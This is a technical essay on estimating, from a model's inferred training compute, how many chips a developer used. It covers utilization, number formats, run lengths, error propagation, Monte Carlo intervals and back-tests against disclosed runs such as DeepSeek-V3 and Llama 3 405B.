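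The formula leaves out restart time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that restarting often takes more than 10 minutes on 10,000 chips. At 10 minutes each, 419 restarts would take 70 hours, or another 5% of the 54 days. If Meta's 41% excludes both losses, its utilization over calendar time was about 38%.

Other estimates vary widely. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites studies in which failures slowed training by up to 43%. *Leto* (2026) simulates clusters of up to 131,072 chips with a failure every 10 minutes, and finds that 83% to 96% of training time remains productive, depending on the recovery method. Reflection reached 92% in the last part of its run, after a planned relaunch with better fault detection and other fixes. A verifier can reasonably assume that a quoted MFU excludes stoppages unless the developer says otherwise, and leaving out the correction for them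 favors the declarer.

### A distribution for utilization

For an H100-class stock, a lognormal with a median of 0.39 and a 90% range of 0.3 to 0.5 fits this evidence fairly well. A 90% range spans 3.29 (2 × 1.645) standard deviations, so the log-standard deviation is ln(0.5/0.3) / 3.29, or about 0.16. Meta's run is near the middle of the range. A run would reach the upper end if it matched the 54% benchmark and lost about 7% of its time to failures, which an excellent engineering team might manage.

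The lower end is too high for many mixture-of-experts runs. If the verifier lowered it to 0.14 to include Beam, the median would fall to 0.26 and σ would rise to 0.39. The central chip count in the example would rise from 32,000 to about 47,000, but the upper end would stay at 0.5, so the declarer's best explanation would hardly change. Keeping the narrower range therefore somewhat reduces the verifier's power to detect understatements but doesn't put an honest declarer at greater risk. The verifier should raise the upper end only on evidence from runs of comparable size, because each increase would let a declarer hide more chips.

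### Faster formats and delivered speed

The H100's rated peak in FP8, an 8-bit format, is 1.978e15 FLOP per second, twice its BF16 peak. The difference is larger on newer chips. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives the GB300 a 4-bit peak three times its 8-bit peak, which is about six times the BF16 peak if 8-bit arithmetic is rated at twice BF16. If a verifier replaced the BF16 peak with the 4-bit peak and left utilization at 0.39, the required chip count would fall by a factor of about six, although no training run speeds up by nearly that much.

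Lower-precision formats fall short of their rated speedups even in isolated matrix multiplications. On a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured 8-bit multiplication at about 1.8 times the speed of BF16 and 4-bit at about 3.4 times, compared with ratings of 2 and 4. The speedup for a whole run is much smaller, because training also involves communication and other operations that a smaller format speeds up less. If multiplications take 70% of the time in BF16 and an 8-bit format makes them 1.84 times as fast, the new running time is 0.30 + 0.70/1.84, or 0.68 of the old one, so the whole run is only 1.47 times as fast. If multiplications take half of the time, as in a mixture-of-experts model, the run is only 1.30 times as fast.

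Measurements of whole training setups agree with this rough calculation, and some show smaller gains. The H100 benchmarks give each format's utilization as a share of that format's own peak, so the delivered gain is twice the 8-bit utilization divided by the BF16 utilization. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports its speedup directly, for training that used 4-bit numbers in most of its multiplications. Pedersen and colleagues monitored the 6,144-chip run at Nvidia for about 30 days. Engineers sometimes switched it from a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic to BF16 alone, and its speed stayed roughly the same.

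| Comparison with BF16 | Rated gain | Delivered gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, 8-bit, 128 H100s | 2× | 1.5× |
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit, about 2,000 H100s | 2× | 1.3× |
| Llama 3 405B, 8-bit, up to 2,304 H100s | 2× | 1.6× |
| *Dory1.0-4B*, 4-bit | at least 4× | about 1.2× |
| Nvidia's mixed-format run, 6,144 GB200s | up to 4× | about 1× |

Utilization and number format are correlated, because a faster format raises the rated peak by more than it raises the actual speed, so the run achieves a smaller share of that peak. Papers also differ on which peak they divide by. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak of whichever format the run used, while *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides a 4-bit run's speed by the BF16 peak and notes that the result can exceed 100%.

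Combining a utilization figure for one precision with the peak speed for another can produce a false accusation. In the Llama 3 405B benchmark, an H100 working in 8-bit ran at 43% of its 8-bit peak of 1.978e15 FLOP per second, or 8.5e14. If a verifier multiplied the 43% by the BF16 peak, they would get half that speed and conclude that the run needed twice as many chips. Multiplying the BF16 utilization of 54% by the 8-bit peak would instead make the chip count about 20% too low.

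The safest procedure is to express everything against the BF16 peak:

sustained throughput = BF16 peak × BF16 utilization × f

The precision factor f is the delivered gain over BF16, so it equals 1 for a BF16 run and 1.59 for the 8-bit benchmark of Llama 3 405B. Defined this way, f already includes most of the correlation between utilization and precision, and the verifier can vary the two separately without counting the rated gain twice.

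### When the format is unknown

Developers currently train large models in both BF16 and smaller formats. Nvidia pretrained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) entirely with a 4-bit recipe, and did the same for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) at what its developers believe is the largest scale so far. Test segments in BF16 differed from the 4-bit run by less than 0.4% in training loss, so a low-precision run's results need not look any worse. Reflection, publishing later, trained Beam mainly in BF16 but prepared 8-bit and 4-bit versions for users. The format of the released weights therefore doesn't reliably show the training format.

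Knowing the chip type would narrow the possible precisions. The H100 has no native 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia introduced with the GB200 generation, so a verifier comparing a model with a stock of H100s mostly has to distinguish BF16 from 8-bit.

That uncertainty is a mixture of two cases, each with its own speed. Let q be the probability that the run used 8-bit arithmetic, and let g be the delivered gain if it did. The natural logarithm of f is then ln(g) with probability q and zero otherwise, which gives

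mean of ln f = q × ln(g)

σ = √(q(1 − q)) × ln(g)

If the two formats are equally likely and the gain is 1.5, σ is 0.20, as in the running example. But the geometric center of f is 1.22 rather than the example's 1, so the central chip count should be about 26,000 instead of 32,000. If the chance of 8-bit is only 20%, σ is 0.16, the center is 1.08, and the central chip count is about 29,000.

The lognormal with median 1 and σ 0.20 is therefore acceptable when the verifier considers BF16 at least 80% likely and F is uncertain by 3× or more. An 8% error in the center then matters little, and the other errors merge the mixture's two peaks into one. The lognormal's 90% range runs from 0.72 to 1.39. The lower half of that range has little support, because hardly any large run would use a format much slower than BF16, but it mainly affects the high end of the chip count.

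When a smaller format is a serious possibility, the verifier should calculate the chip count separately for each format and weight the results. In the example, the 8-bit case alone gives about 21,000 chips, assuming a gain of 1.5. A developer who claims to have trained in 8-bit could support the claim with training logs, or by repeating a short part of the run at the claimed speed while inspectors watch.

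### Disclosed run lengths

Published durations of recent runs are mostly shorter than the example's 60 to 150 days. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days, and a reinforcement-learning stage on roughly 10,500 chips then took about four weeks. If F covers only pretraining, T must exclude those four weeks. Pretraining for *EngGPT2* took about 23 days on at most 512 chips. Nvidia's mixed-format run lasted at least 30 days, the period for which Pedersen and colleagues had data. Epoch AI gives 54 days for Llama 3 405B.

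The 54 days may not cover the full run. Training a 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6e25 FLOP, which would take 16,384 H100s at 41% utilization about 63 days, even with no failures. A published duration can describe only part of a run, so a verifier should check it against the published FLOP before relying on it.

Beam and *EngGPT2* were also far smaller jobs than a run of 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI collected 38 training durations from models that were among the five largest by compute when they were released. Those durations have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). On that trend they would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, which implies about six months for a leading model in mid-2026.

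Six months is longer than the example's range of 60 to 150 days. That range therefore suits a large run by a developer in a hurry, but it may be too short for a leader's biggest model of 2026. If the verifier raised the upper end to 190 days, the median would become 107 days and σ would rise from 0.28 to 0.35. Developers usually disclose durations for open models, so the 38 data points provide less evidence than their number suggests about the most secretive companies, whose declarations a verifier might most want to check.

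### How long could the run have lasted?

A declarer can always answer a high chip count by saying that the run took longer, so the longest credible duration sets the low end of the chip count. The table gives the number of H100s needed for the example's 1e26 FLOP, with a precision factor of 1.

| Run length | Chips at utilization 0.39 | Chips at utilization 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 50,000 | 39,000 |
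| 95 days | 32,000 | 25,000 |
| 150 days | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| 262 days (8.6 months) | 11,500 | 8,900 |
| 432 days (14.2 months) | 6,900 | 5,400 |

At 150 days, the declared 8,000 chips are still far too few. At 8.6 months (262 days) they are nearly enough if the engineering was excellent, and at 14.2 months they are enough with average engineering. Under the example's lognormal, a run of 262 days or more has a probability of about 1 in 7,000. That number comes from the shape of the curve, since nobody has enough data to estimate such a rare event, so a verifier shouldn't base an accusation on it when the run's dates would be better evidence.

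The release date and the date the chips became available limit how long the run could have lasted. The run must have ended somewhat before the release, because the developer also needs time for later training stages and testing. If the declarer's own inventory shows that the 8,000 chips arrived 200 days before the release, they could not have worked on the model for the 375 days needed at a utilization of 0.39. Dates for a whole chip generation help too. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large-scale run on GB200 racks. A developer who released a model in February 2026 and says it used only those racks can hardly claim a run much longer than six months. The developer could have started the run on older chips and moved it to newer ones, but then the declaration should also include the older chips.

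The gap between a model's training-data cutoff (the date of the latest material it learned from) and its release is a safe upper limit on run length only if other evidence shows that the latest material was in the training data from the beginning. Developers often change the data partway through a run. *Dory1.0-4B*, for example, switched to a different mixture after about 3 trillion of its 6 trillion tokens. A developer could add recent text at a switch like this, which would put the cutoff months after the run began. A verifier who treated the gap as the maximum run length would then overestimate the chip count and might accuse an honest developer.

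### Why very long runs are overtaken

There is also an economic argument against very long runs. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who wants the most computation for its money by a fixed deadline D. Starting early leaves more time to train, but waiting allows the developer to buy better chips. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate r, then a run that starts at time s collects an amount proportional to

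e^(rs) × (D − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives D − s = 1/r. A run longer than 1/r is worse than one that starts later and finishes at the same time.

The limit on run length depends on what improves while the developer waits. If only hardware improves, at the 2022 estimate of r = 0.281 a year, the limit is 3.6 years. Better training methods add 0.541 to the rate and shorten the limit to 1.2 years. Growing budgets shorten it further, to 6.5 months if the developer must commit to its hardware at the start. If the developer can buy more chips during the run, a case the page's editors added in May 2026, the limit is 10.2 months.

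Epoch AI later updated the calculation using faster progress in methods, by a factor of 3 a year, and hardware improvement by a factor of 1.35 a year. The corresponding rates, ln(3) = 1.10 and ln(1.35) = 0.30, add up to 1.40, and 1/1.40 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

These limits describe what a developer would sensibly choose, but developers don't seem to choose this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* finds that the lengths of past runs are consistent with every limit except the shortest, but that developers often train on outdated hardware, which the model doesn't predict. So the limits may roughly match observed run lengths even though the explanation for them is doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues themselves note that developers who rent chips have reason to use many more chips for much less time.

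A chip agreement also changes the assumptions, which is a bigger problem for the verifier. If a cap or an export ban prevents a developer from getting more or better chips, waiting brings only better training methods. Epoch AI estimates that these improve threefold a year, which makes the limit 1/1.10 years, or about 11 months. Its range of 2 to 6 times a year gives limits of 7 to 17 months. The 8,000 chips in the example would need 375 days, a little over 12 months, which is inside that range. An honest developer with a fixed stock could therefore have a good reason to train for a year. This makes the economic argument weakest where a verifier would want to use it, and although it can make a long run less likely, only the run's dates can rule one out.

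The running example keeps the following ranges, which suit a stock of H100-class chips, a run that probably used BF16, and dates that make a run much longer than 150 days unlikely.

| Input | Median | 90% range | σ | End that favors the declarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization, against the BF16 peak | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.16 | high |
| Precision factor | 1 | 0.72 to 1.39 | 0.20 | high |
| Run length | 95 days | 60 to 150 days | 0.28 | long |

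## Combining the errors into a chip-count interval

The verifier has a median and a log-standard deviation σ for each of the four uncertain inputs. The medians give the central estimate of about 32,000 chips. The verifier has to combine the four σ values into one to find how far the true number could lie from that estimate.

### Adding errors in logarithms

In natural logarithms, the chip-count equation becomes a sum:

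ln N = ln F − ln(rated peak) − ln(utilization) − ln(precision factor) − ln T

The rated peak is a published number and adds no error. If the other four inputs are lognormal, their logarithms follow bell curves. Adding or subtracting independent bell curves gives another bell curve, whose variance (the square of σ) is the sum of their variances. The procedure is then:

1. Write each input as a median and a 90% range.
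2. Convert each range to σ by dividing ln(upper end / lower end) by 3.29. Some sources give 80% ranges, as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does, and these need 2.56 instead.
3. Square the σ values and add them.
4. Take the square root, which gives the total σ.
5. Calculate the error factor, e^(1.645 × σ).
6. Divide and multiply the central estimate by the error factor to get the 90% interval.

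If F is known within 3×, steps 3 and 4 give

σ² = 0.668² + 0.155² + 0.200² + 0.279² = 0.588

σ = 0.767

The error factor is 3.5, so the interval runs from about 9,000 to 112,000 chips. The total σ is well below 1.30, the sum of the four σ values, because independent errors partly cancel. The errors may not be fully independent, though, since a run that lasted longer than the verifier thought may also have had worse utilization.

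| F known within | Total σ | Error factor | 90% interval for N | Chance that N is 8,000 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.77 | 3.5 | 9,000 to 112,000 | 4% |
| 10× | 1.45 | 10.9 | 2,900 to 345,000 | 17% |
| 31× | 2.13 | 33 | 950 to 1.1 million | 26% |

The declared stock of 8,000 chips falls just outside the first interval and well inside the other two. Falling outside a 90% interval doesn't automatically justify an accusation, because the verifier has to choose the exclusion threshold separately.

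### Which measurement to improve

Because the variances add, each input has a definite share of the total.

| Input | F within 3× | F within 10× | F within 31× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred training FLOP | 76% | 93% | 97% |
| Run length | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Precision factor | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Utilization | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |

The verifier should work on F first. If it learned the exact run length, number format and utilization but still knew F only within 3×, the error factor would fall from 3.5 to 3. Halving the σ of F, so that F is known within about 1.7×, would reduce the error factor to 2.3 and raise the low end of the interval from 9,000 to about 14,000 chips. If the verifier knows F only within 10×, a trustworthy token count could reduce the error factor from 10.9 to 3.5, far more than any research into utilization could. F remains the largest source of error until the verifier knows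 it within about 1.6×, after which the run length contributes more.

These shares describe only the width of the interval. Learning an input's true value also moves the center, which can matter more when the low end is close to the declared stock. If the verifier learns that the run lasted 150 days, the central estimate falls to 20,000 and the interval starts at about 6,200, so the declared 8,000 chips might have been enough. If the run lasted 60 days, the central estimate rises to 50,000 and the interval starts above 15,000. The run's dates could therefore settle the case even though they account for only 13% of the variance, and they are probably much easier to get than a trustworthy token count.

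### Errors that move together

Adding the variances is correct only if the errors are independent. If they aren't, each pair of inputs contributes a covariance term:

σ² = (sum of the four variances) + 2 × (sum over pairs of s₁ × s₂ × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two inputs. The sign s is +1 for F and −1 for the three inputs that divide it. The signs of any two inputs in the denominator multiply to +1, so a positive correlation between those inputs widens the interval.

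Utilization and the precision factor are probably positively correlated, because mixture-of-experts models tend to be low on both. With ρ = 0.5, the correlation adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.155 × 0.200 = 0.031 to the variance. The total σ rises from 0.767 to 0.787, and the low end of the interval drops from about 9,000 to 8,700 chips, so the verifier could ignore the correlation without much harm.

If the verifier worked with rated peaks, the correlation would be negative and would matter more. Epoch AI's forecast uses a peak of 990 to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, depending on the format, and a utilization of 20 to 60%. Epoch AI notes that its starting point could represent 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization or 8-bit at 25%, which amount to the same speed. If both ranges are 80% intervals and peak and utilization are independent, the σ of sustained throughput is 0.51. A correlation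 of −0.5 reduces it to 0.38. A verifier who overlooked the correlation would get an interval that is too wide, which favors the declarer.

One way to avoid the problem is to rewrite correlated inputs in terms of more fundamental ones that are independent. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2008), a guide also known as JCGM 101, suggests this approach. Defining the precision factor by delivered speed already does most of this.

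A correlation between F and the run length has more effect, because the σ of F is so large. The correlation could be positive or negative. Bigger training runs tend to take longer, so if the true F is higher than the estimate, the run was probably longer too. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the error factor from 3.5 to 3.1. But a developer with few chips has reason to use less computation and to train for longer, which makes the correlation negative. At −0.3 the error factor is 4.0, and the interval starts at about 8,000 chips, which is the declared stock. An honest developer in the example would have few chips, so the verifier should at least check whether its conclusion still holds under a negative correlation.

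### Where the closed form fails

The variances of independent inputs add regardless of the shape of their distributions. Only the step from σ to a 90% interval assumes a normal distribution, because the multiplier 1.645 is specific to it. OIML warns that this step may be invalid when the dominant input isn't normally distributed. In the chip-count equation the dominant input is F, so a departure from normality matters much more in F than in the precision factor.

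F could easily be a mixture of two cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer started from someone else's base weights and used only 2e25 FLOP itself, and an 80% chance that it did all 1e26 FLOP itself. With an error of 3× in either case, the 90% interval runs from about 3,700 to 102,000 chips. A lognormal with the same mean and σ in logarithms would give 4,400 to 119,000, which is too high at both ends. Ignoring the possibility of borrowed weights would be a much worse mistake, because it would put the low end at 9,000.

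A lognormal for run length can also include runs that a hard limit rules out. If the chips' arrival date limits the run to 110 days, the example's lognormal gives about a 30% chance to longer runs. Excluding those runs raises the central estimate to about 36,000 chips and the low end to nearly 11,000. A limit of 200 days would change almost nothing, since the lognormal gives longer runs only a 0.4% chance.

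Heavy tails are harder to notice, because two distributions with the same 90% interval can spread the remaining 10% differently. The t-distribution, which statisticians use when they have estimated a spread from only a few measurements, has heavier tails than the bell curve. Fewer measurements mean fewer degrees of freedom and heavier tails. If ln F follows a bell curve and F is known within 3×, the chance that the verifier overestimated F by more than tenfold is about 1 in 3,500. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same 90% interval, it is about 1 in 125. Very small probabilities therefore depend heavily on which curve the verifier chose.

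### Monte Carlo propagation

The general solution is to let a computer draw random values for all the inputs, calculate N each time, and look at the spread of the results. This is the Monte Carlo method. Adapted to the chip count, the procedure in JCGM 101 is:

```
M = 1,000,000
repeat M times:
    draw F, utilization, precision factor and T (in seconds)
        from their joint distribution
    N = F / (9.89e14 × utilization × precision factor × T)
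    store N
sort the M stored values from lowest to highest
central estimate = the middle value
low end  = value number 50,000
high end = value number 950,000
```

Each complication from the previous section changes how the program draws values. For a mixture, the program first draws which case applies and then draws a value from that case. For a hard limit, it discards any draw that breaks the limit and draws again. For two correlated inputs, it draws independent values z₁ and z₂ from a standard bell curve, uses z₁ for the first input, and uses ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂ for the second. The chance that 8,000 chips were enough is the share of stored chip counts at or below 8,000.

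OIML says that a million draws will often give a 95% interval correct to one or two significant digits. It also recommends at least 10,000 / (1 − p) draws for an interval with probability p, which is 100,000 for a 90% interval. For a formula as simple as this one, a million draws take a few seconds on an ordinary computer. More draws reduce only the simulation's random error, not the error from badly chosen input distributions.

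The verifier should report the median chip count as its estimate. OIML normally uses the average, although it notes that the average may not suit every application. The average of a lognormal is above the median, and the gap grows with σ. In the example, the average is about 42,000 chips with F known within 3×, 90,000 within 10× and 310,000 within 31×, while the median stays at 32,000. If the verifier reported the average, it would claim the developer had used more chips the less it knew about F.

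OIML also allows two kinds of interval. The equal-tailed interval, which the pseudocode above uses, leaves equal probability on each side. The other is the shortest interval with the required probability. With F known within 3×, the shortest 90% interval runs from about 3,600 to 85,000 chips and includes the declared 8,000, while the equal-tailed one starts at 9,000 and excludes it. Both are correct 90% intervals, so the verifier should commit to one before seeing any results. The equal-tailed interval is the right one here because its low end has a clear meaning (a 5% chance that fewer chips were enough).

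### Multiplying the worst cases together

A more cautious verifier might skip the probabilities and set every input to the end of its range that favors the declarer. With F at 3.3e25 FLOP, utilization at 0.50, a precision factor of 1.39 and a run of 150 days, the required count is about 3,700 chips, so the declared 8,000 are easily enough. Setting every input to the opposite end gives about 270,000. The range extends a factor of 8.5 either side of the central estimate, compared with 3.5 for the 90% interval.

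The worst-case range is wide because it assumes that all four inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four lie at or beyond the ends that favor the declarer is 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000. The required count can also fall below 3,700 in other ways, for example through a very large error in F alone, but the total chance is only about 0.3%. A verifier using this range would clear nearly every honest developer, but also many dishonest ones.

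The range isn't a true worst case either, because it combines 90% ranges for the inputs. An honest developer's run could last 160 days, which is outside the range for run length. To get a guarantee, the verifier would need hard limits on the inputs. Dates can limit the run length and hardware can limit the speed, but F has no obvious lower limit unless the developer's token count is well documented.

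Even so, multiplying the ends is sometimes better justified. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked a mailing list of risk analysts what can be said about A × B if A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the ends and answered 0.06 to 0.2. Nearly a third suggested a probabilistic approach, mostly a Monte Carlo simulation that treats every value in each range as equally likely. That simulation makes middling products much more likely than extreme ones. Ferson objects that nothing in the problem supports this, since the true values could both be at the ends.

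When only the limits are known, OIML instead assigns equal probability to every value between them, on the principle that this adds the least information. But the result depends on how the verifier expresses the quantity. If the run lasted between 60 and 150 days and every duration is equally likely, the median is 105 days and the central chip count is about 29,000. If the verifier instead describes the run by its speed, the fraction completed per day, and treats every speed between 1/150 and 1/60 as equally likely, the median is 86 days and the central count is 35,000. The verifier has the same information in both cases. This seems to me a good reason to follow Ferson when only the limits are known, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in F.

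A probability box, or p-box, lets the verifier combine the two approaches. It consists of two curves giving the highest and lowest probability that a quantity lies below each value. Roy, Oberkampf and Patil (2016) build p-boxes for an engineering problem, using distributions for inputs that vary and intervals for most of the inputs that are poorly known. Suppose the verifier knows only that the run lasted between 60 and 150 days, and keeps the lognormal distributions for everything else, with F known within 3×. The chance that 8,000 chips were enough is 0.5% if the run lasted 60 days and 10% if it lasted 150. The verifier can then report a chance between 0.5% and 10%, instead of a single figure of 4% that depends on the distribution assumed for the run's length.

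If a range describes variation that the verifier has observed, such as utilization across many comparable runs, a distribution is appropriate, and multiplying the ends of the ranges discards information. If the range expresses ignorance, an interval is better. The uncertainty in F often includes both random variation between training runs and ignorance about which of two sets of scaling-law constants is right. If one set implies 32,000 chips and the other implies a ninth of that, about 3,500, averaging their logarithms gives about 10,500, which neither set supports. Ferson notes that analysts disagree about whether to average competing models. A verifier considering an accusation should calculate the interval under each model and keep the full range of results.

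P-boxes also work when nobody knows how the inputs depend on one another. In one of Ferson's examples, the product of two lognormal quantities exceeds a limit 6.5% of the time if they are independent, but anywhere from 0 to 25% of the time if their dependence is unknown. If F and the combined denominator can depend on each other in any way, the same calculation for the chip count gives a chance between 0 and 18% that 8,000 chips were enough. The covariance formula would give at most about 9% across all possible correlations, because correlation describes just one kind of dependence. The upper bound of 18% requires a rather contrived dependence, so it is better as a check on the 4% figure than as a replacement for it.

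### Are the probabilities real?

All the distributions in the example involve judgment, and a declarer could argue that this makes the stated confidence an illusion. OIML describes a distribution as a degree of belief, not a frequency, and says the information behind it can include professional judgment. It also calls the result a "coverage interval" and advises against "confidence interval", which has a different meaning in statistics.

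Ferson argues that such beliefs don't belong in regulatory risk analysis, however well trained the analyst. Two analysts can reasonably hold different beliefs, and the public needs to know the frequency of harm. The argument applies strongly to chip declarations, because the false-accusation rate is also a frequency and the analyst may work for a rival government. If that analyst narrows the range for F slightly, 8,000 chips moves outside the interval, and the arithmetic looks just as rigorous.

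Ferson also gives the reply that most probability theorists have abandoned the strict frequency view. The developer trained this model only once, so there is no frequency with which the run lasted 95 days. A verifier who refused to use degrees of belief could say very little about any single model. The reply justifies using subjective distributions, but it doesn't show that a particular verifier's distributions are good.

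A verifier can check these assumptions with sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption and recalculating to see whether the conclusion holds. In its forecast, Epoch AI moved one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value, and found that hardware efficiency and training time had little effect compared with inputs that had much wider ranges. Changing one input at a time can miss the combined effect of several modest errors, so the last row of this table changes all four. F is known within 3× in every row.

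| Changed assumption | Central estimate | Low end of 90% interval | Chance that N is 8,000 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 9,000 | 4% |
| Utilization up to 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 29,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Run length up to 190 days instead of 150 | 28,000 | 7,600 | 6% |
| 8-bit training as likely as BF16 | 26,000 | 7,300 | 6% |
| The 3× interval for F holds the truth only 80% of the time | 32,000 | 6,800 | 7% |
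| All four changes | 21,000 | 4,300 | 16% |

None of these changes is extreme, and any one of them lowers the bottom of the interval to the declared stock of 8,000 chips or below. The claim that 8,000 chips lie outside the 90% interval is therefore fragile, even with the best of the three classes of FLOP estimate. The claim that 8,000 chips were probably too few is much more robust, because it holds even when all four changes are made at once. To dispute it, a declarer would have to say which assumption is wrong and by how much.

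To find out which row of the table is closest to the truth, the verifier needs training runs whose chip counts are already known, because sensitivity analysis can't show this. If the verifier's 90% intervals contain the true count in about 90% of those runs, the declarer can inspect that record as evidence for the stated confidence, whatever mixture of data and judgment went into the distributions.

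## Testing chip-count intervals against known training runs

A verifier's 90% intervals are calibrated if they contain the true chip count about 90% of the time. To check this, the verifier has to calculate intervals for many training runs with disclosed hardware, without using the disclosures.

The direction of the misses also matters. If the intervals often fall entirely above the true count, the verifier is overestimating chip counts and will accuse honest developers, whereas intervals that often fall entirely below it will lead the verifier to overlook hidden chips. A calibrated method misses about 5% of the time on each side.

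### How to run the test

A back-test applies a method to past cases with known answers. For chip counts, it could work like this:

1. Fix the input ranges and the rule for calculating the interval before looking at any disclosed hardware.
2. Have one analyst collect disclosed runs and delete the number of chips, the chip-hours, the duration and the utilization from each file.
3. Have another analyst estimate F from what remains. If the verifier expects to face developers who don't publish token counts, delete those too.
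4. Calculate the 90% interval for each run.
5. Reveal the true count and record its percentile in the verifier's distribution.

A true count at the 50th percentile equals the central estimate, and one below the 5th or above the 95th is outside the interval. Over many runs, a calibrated method spreads the percentiles evenly between 0 and 100. If they bunch at one end, the method is biased, even if most of the intervals contain the true count. An analyst who works in this field may well remember the true counts even after they are deleted, which is a good reason to fix the ranges in advance.

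The main obstacle is a shortage of usable training runs. The test requires a run's active parameter count, token count, chip type, chip count and duration, and leading developers rarely publish all five. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that outsiders have linked both OpenAI and Anthropic to three families of chips, but neither company says which chips trained which model. Epoch AI has collected 38 training durations, but these supply only one of the five details.

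Even ten usable runs would be a weak test. If a verifier's intervals contained the true chip count only 80% of the time, there would still be a 38% chance that at least nine of the ten contained it. An agreement could make more runs available by having developers show inspectors the records of older runs in confidence, as these records are probably less sensitive than those of current runs.

### DeepSeek-V3 in full

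The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and disclosed an unusual amount about it. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The work took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. (The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same BF16 peak but slower links between chips.) The rest follows by arithmetic:

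F ≈ 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 = 3.3e24 FLOP

run length = 2,788,000 hours / 2,048 = 1,361 hours, or 57 days

sustained throughput = 3.29e24 / (2,788,000 × 3,600) = 3.27e14 FLOP per second

utilization = 3.27e14 / 9.89e14 = 33%

The 33% is a share of the BF16 peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and the same speed is 16.5% of the 8-bit peak of 1.978e15 FLOP/s. A verifier who paired the 16.5% with the BF16 peak would conclude that DeepSeek needed about 4,100 chips, twice the real number. A verifier also can't separate utilization from the precision factor using the disclosure alone. If 8-bit arithmetic made the run 1.3 times as fast, as in the earlier calculation for mixture-of-experts models, utilization in BF16 would have been about 25%.

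The chip-count equation returns 2,048 chips from these results, but this isn't a test because the utilization was calculated from the chip count. In a blind test, the verifier would use the medians and ranges from the running example, with F known within 3×. The central estimate would then be about 1,000 chips, half the true number. Most of the error comes from the assumed run length (95 days instead of the actual 57), and the rest from the assumed utilization (39% instead of 33%).

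### Four runs, two hits

Developers disclosed enough for the same calculation on three other runs described earlier: Meta's Llama 3 405B, Reflection's Beam from 2026, and *EngGPT2*, a much smaller run whose chip-hours and duration imply about 450 chips on average. Each row uses the rated BF16 peak of the chip the developer trained on.

| Run | Estimated chips | 90% interval | Actual chips | Percentile of actual count |
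|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 | 290 to 3,700 | 2,048 H800s | 81st |
| Llama 3 405B | 12,000 | 3,300 to 41,000 | 16,384 H100s | 68th |
| Beam | 470 | 130 to 1,600 | 6,144 GB300s | above the 99th |
| *EngGPT2* | 57 | 16 to 200 | about 450 A100s | above the 99th |

Only two of the four intervals contain the true count, and the estimate for Beam is too low by a factor of 13. Reflection finished in 21.9 days instead of 95, a factor of 4.3, and its utilization over that time was about 13% instead of 39%, another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give the factor of 13, which no reasonable error in F could offset.

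All four estimates are too low, which would happen by chance one time in 16. This suggests the example's ranges assume longer and more efficient runs than developers typically disclose. A verifier using these ranges would therefore miss some hidden chips, but would not have accused any of these four developers if they had declared their true stock.

That is reassuring but doesn't prove much. If none of n runs falls below the low end of its interval, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

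p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four runs, p is 53%. The verifier would need 59 runs without a failure to bring p down to 5%. The four runs also aren't an entirely independent test, because the example's utilization range already takes Meta's run into account and deliberately leaves Beam out.

A wide interval for F can also hide mistakes in the other inputs. If the verifier trusted DeepSeek's token count and treated F as exact, the error factor would fall from 3.5 to 1.9. The interval for V3 would then be about 560 to 1,900 chips, just missing the true count of 2,048. The run lasted 57 days, slightly less than the 60 to 150 days the verifier had assumed, and the 3× uncertainty in F had hidden this mismatch.

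The verifier could extend the ranges down to a run length of 22 days and a utilization of 0.14, which are close to Beam's figures, but it seems better to wait for more runs similar in size to the one in dispute, even if some violations are missed. Extending the ranges would widen the intervals but also raise their centers. For the running example, the central estimate would rise from 32,000 to 77,000 chips, and the low end of the 90% interval from 9,000 to about 15,000. The verifier would have made accusations easier on the basis of one or two runs, both far smaller than the disputed one.

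### Reading the chip type from the weights

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published on November 12, 2026, identifies the type of chip that created a model's starting weights. It tests this inference on a larger set of disclosed runs, then estimates how many chips five Chinese training runs needed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, while the H100 and H800 belong to the previous generation, Hopper.

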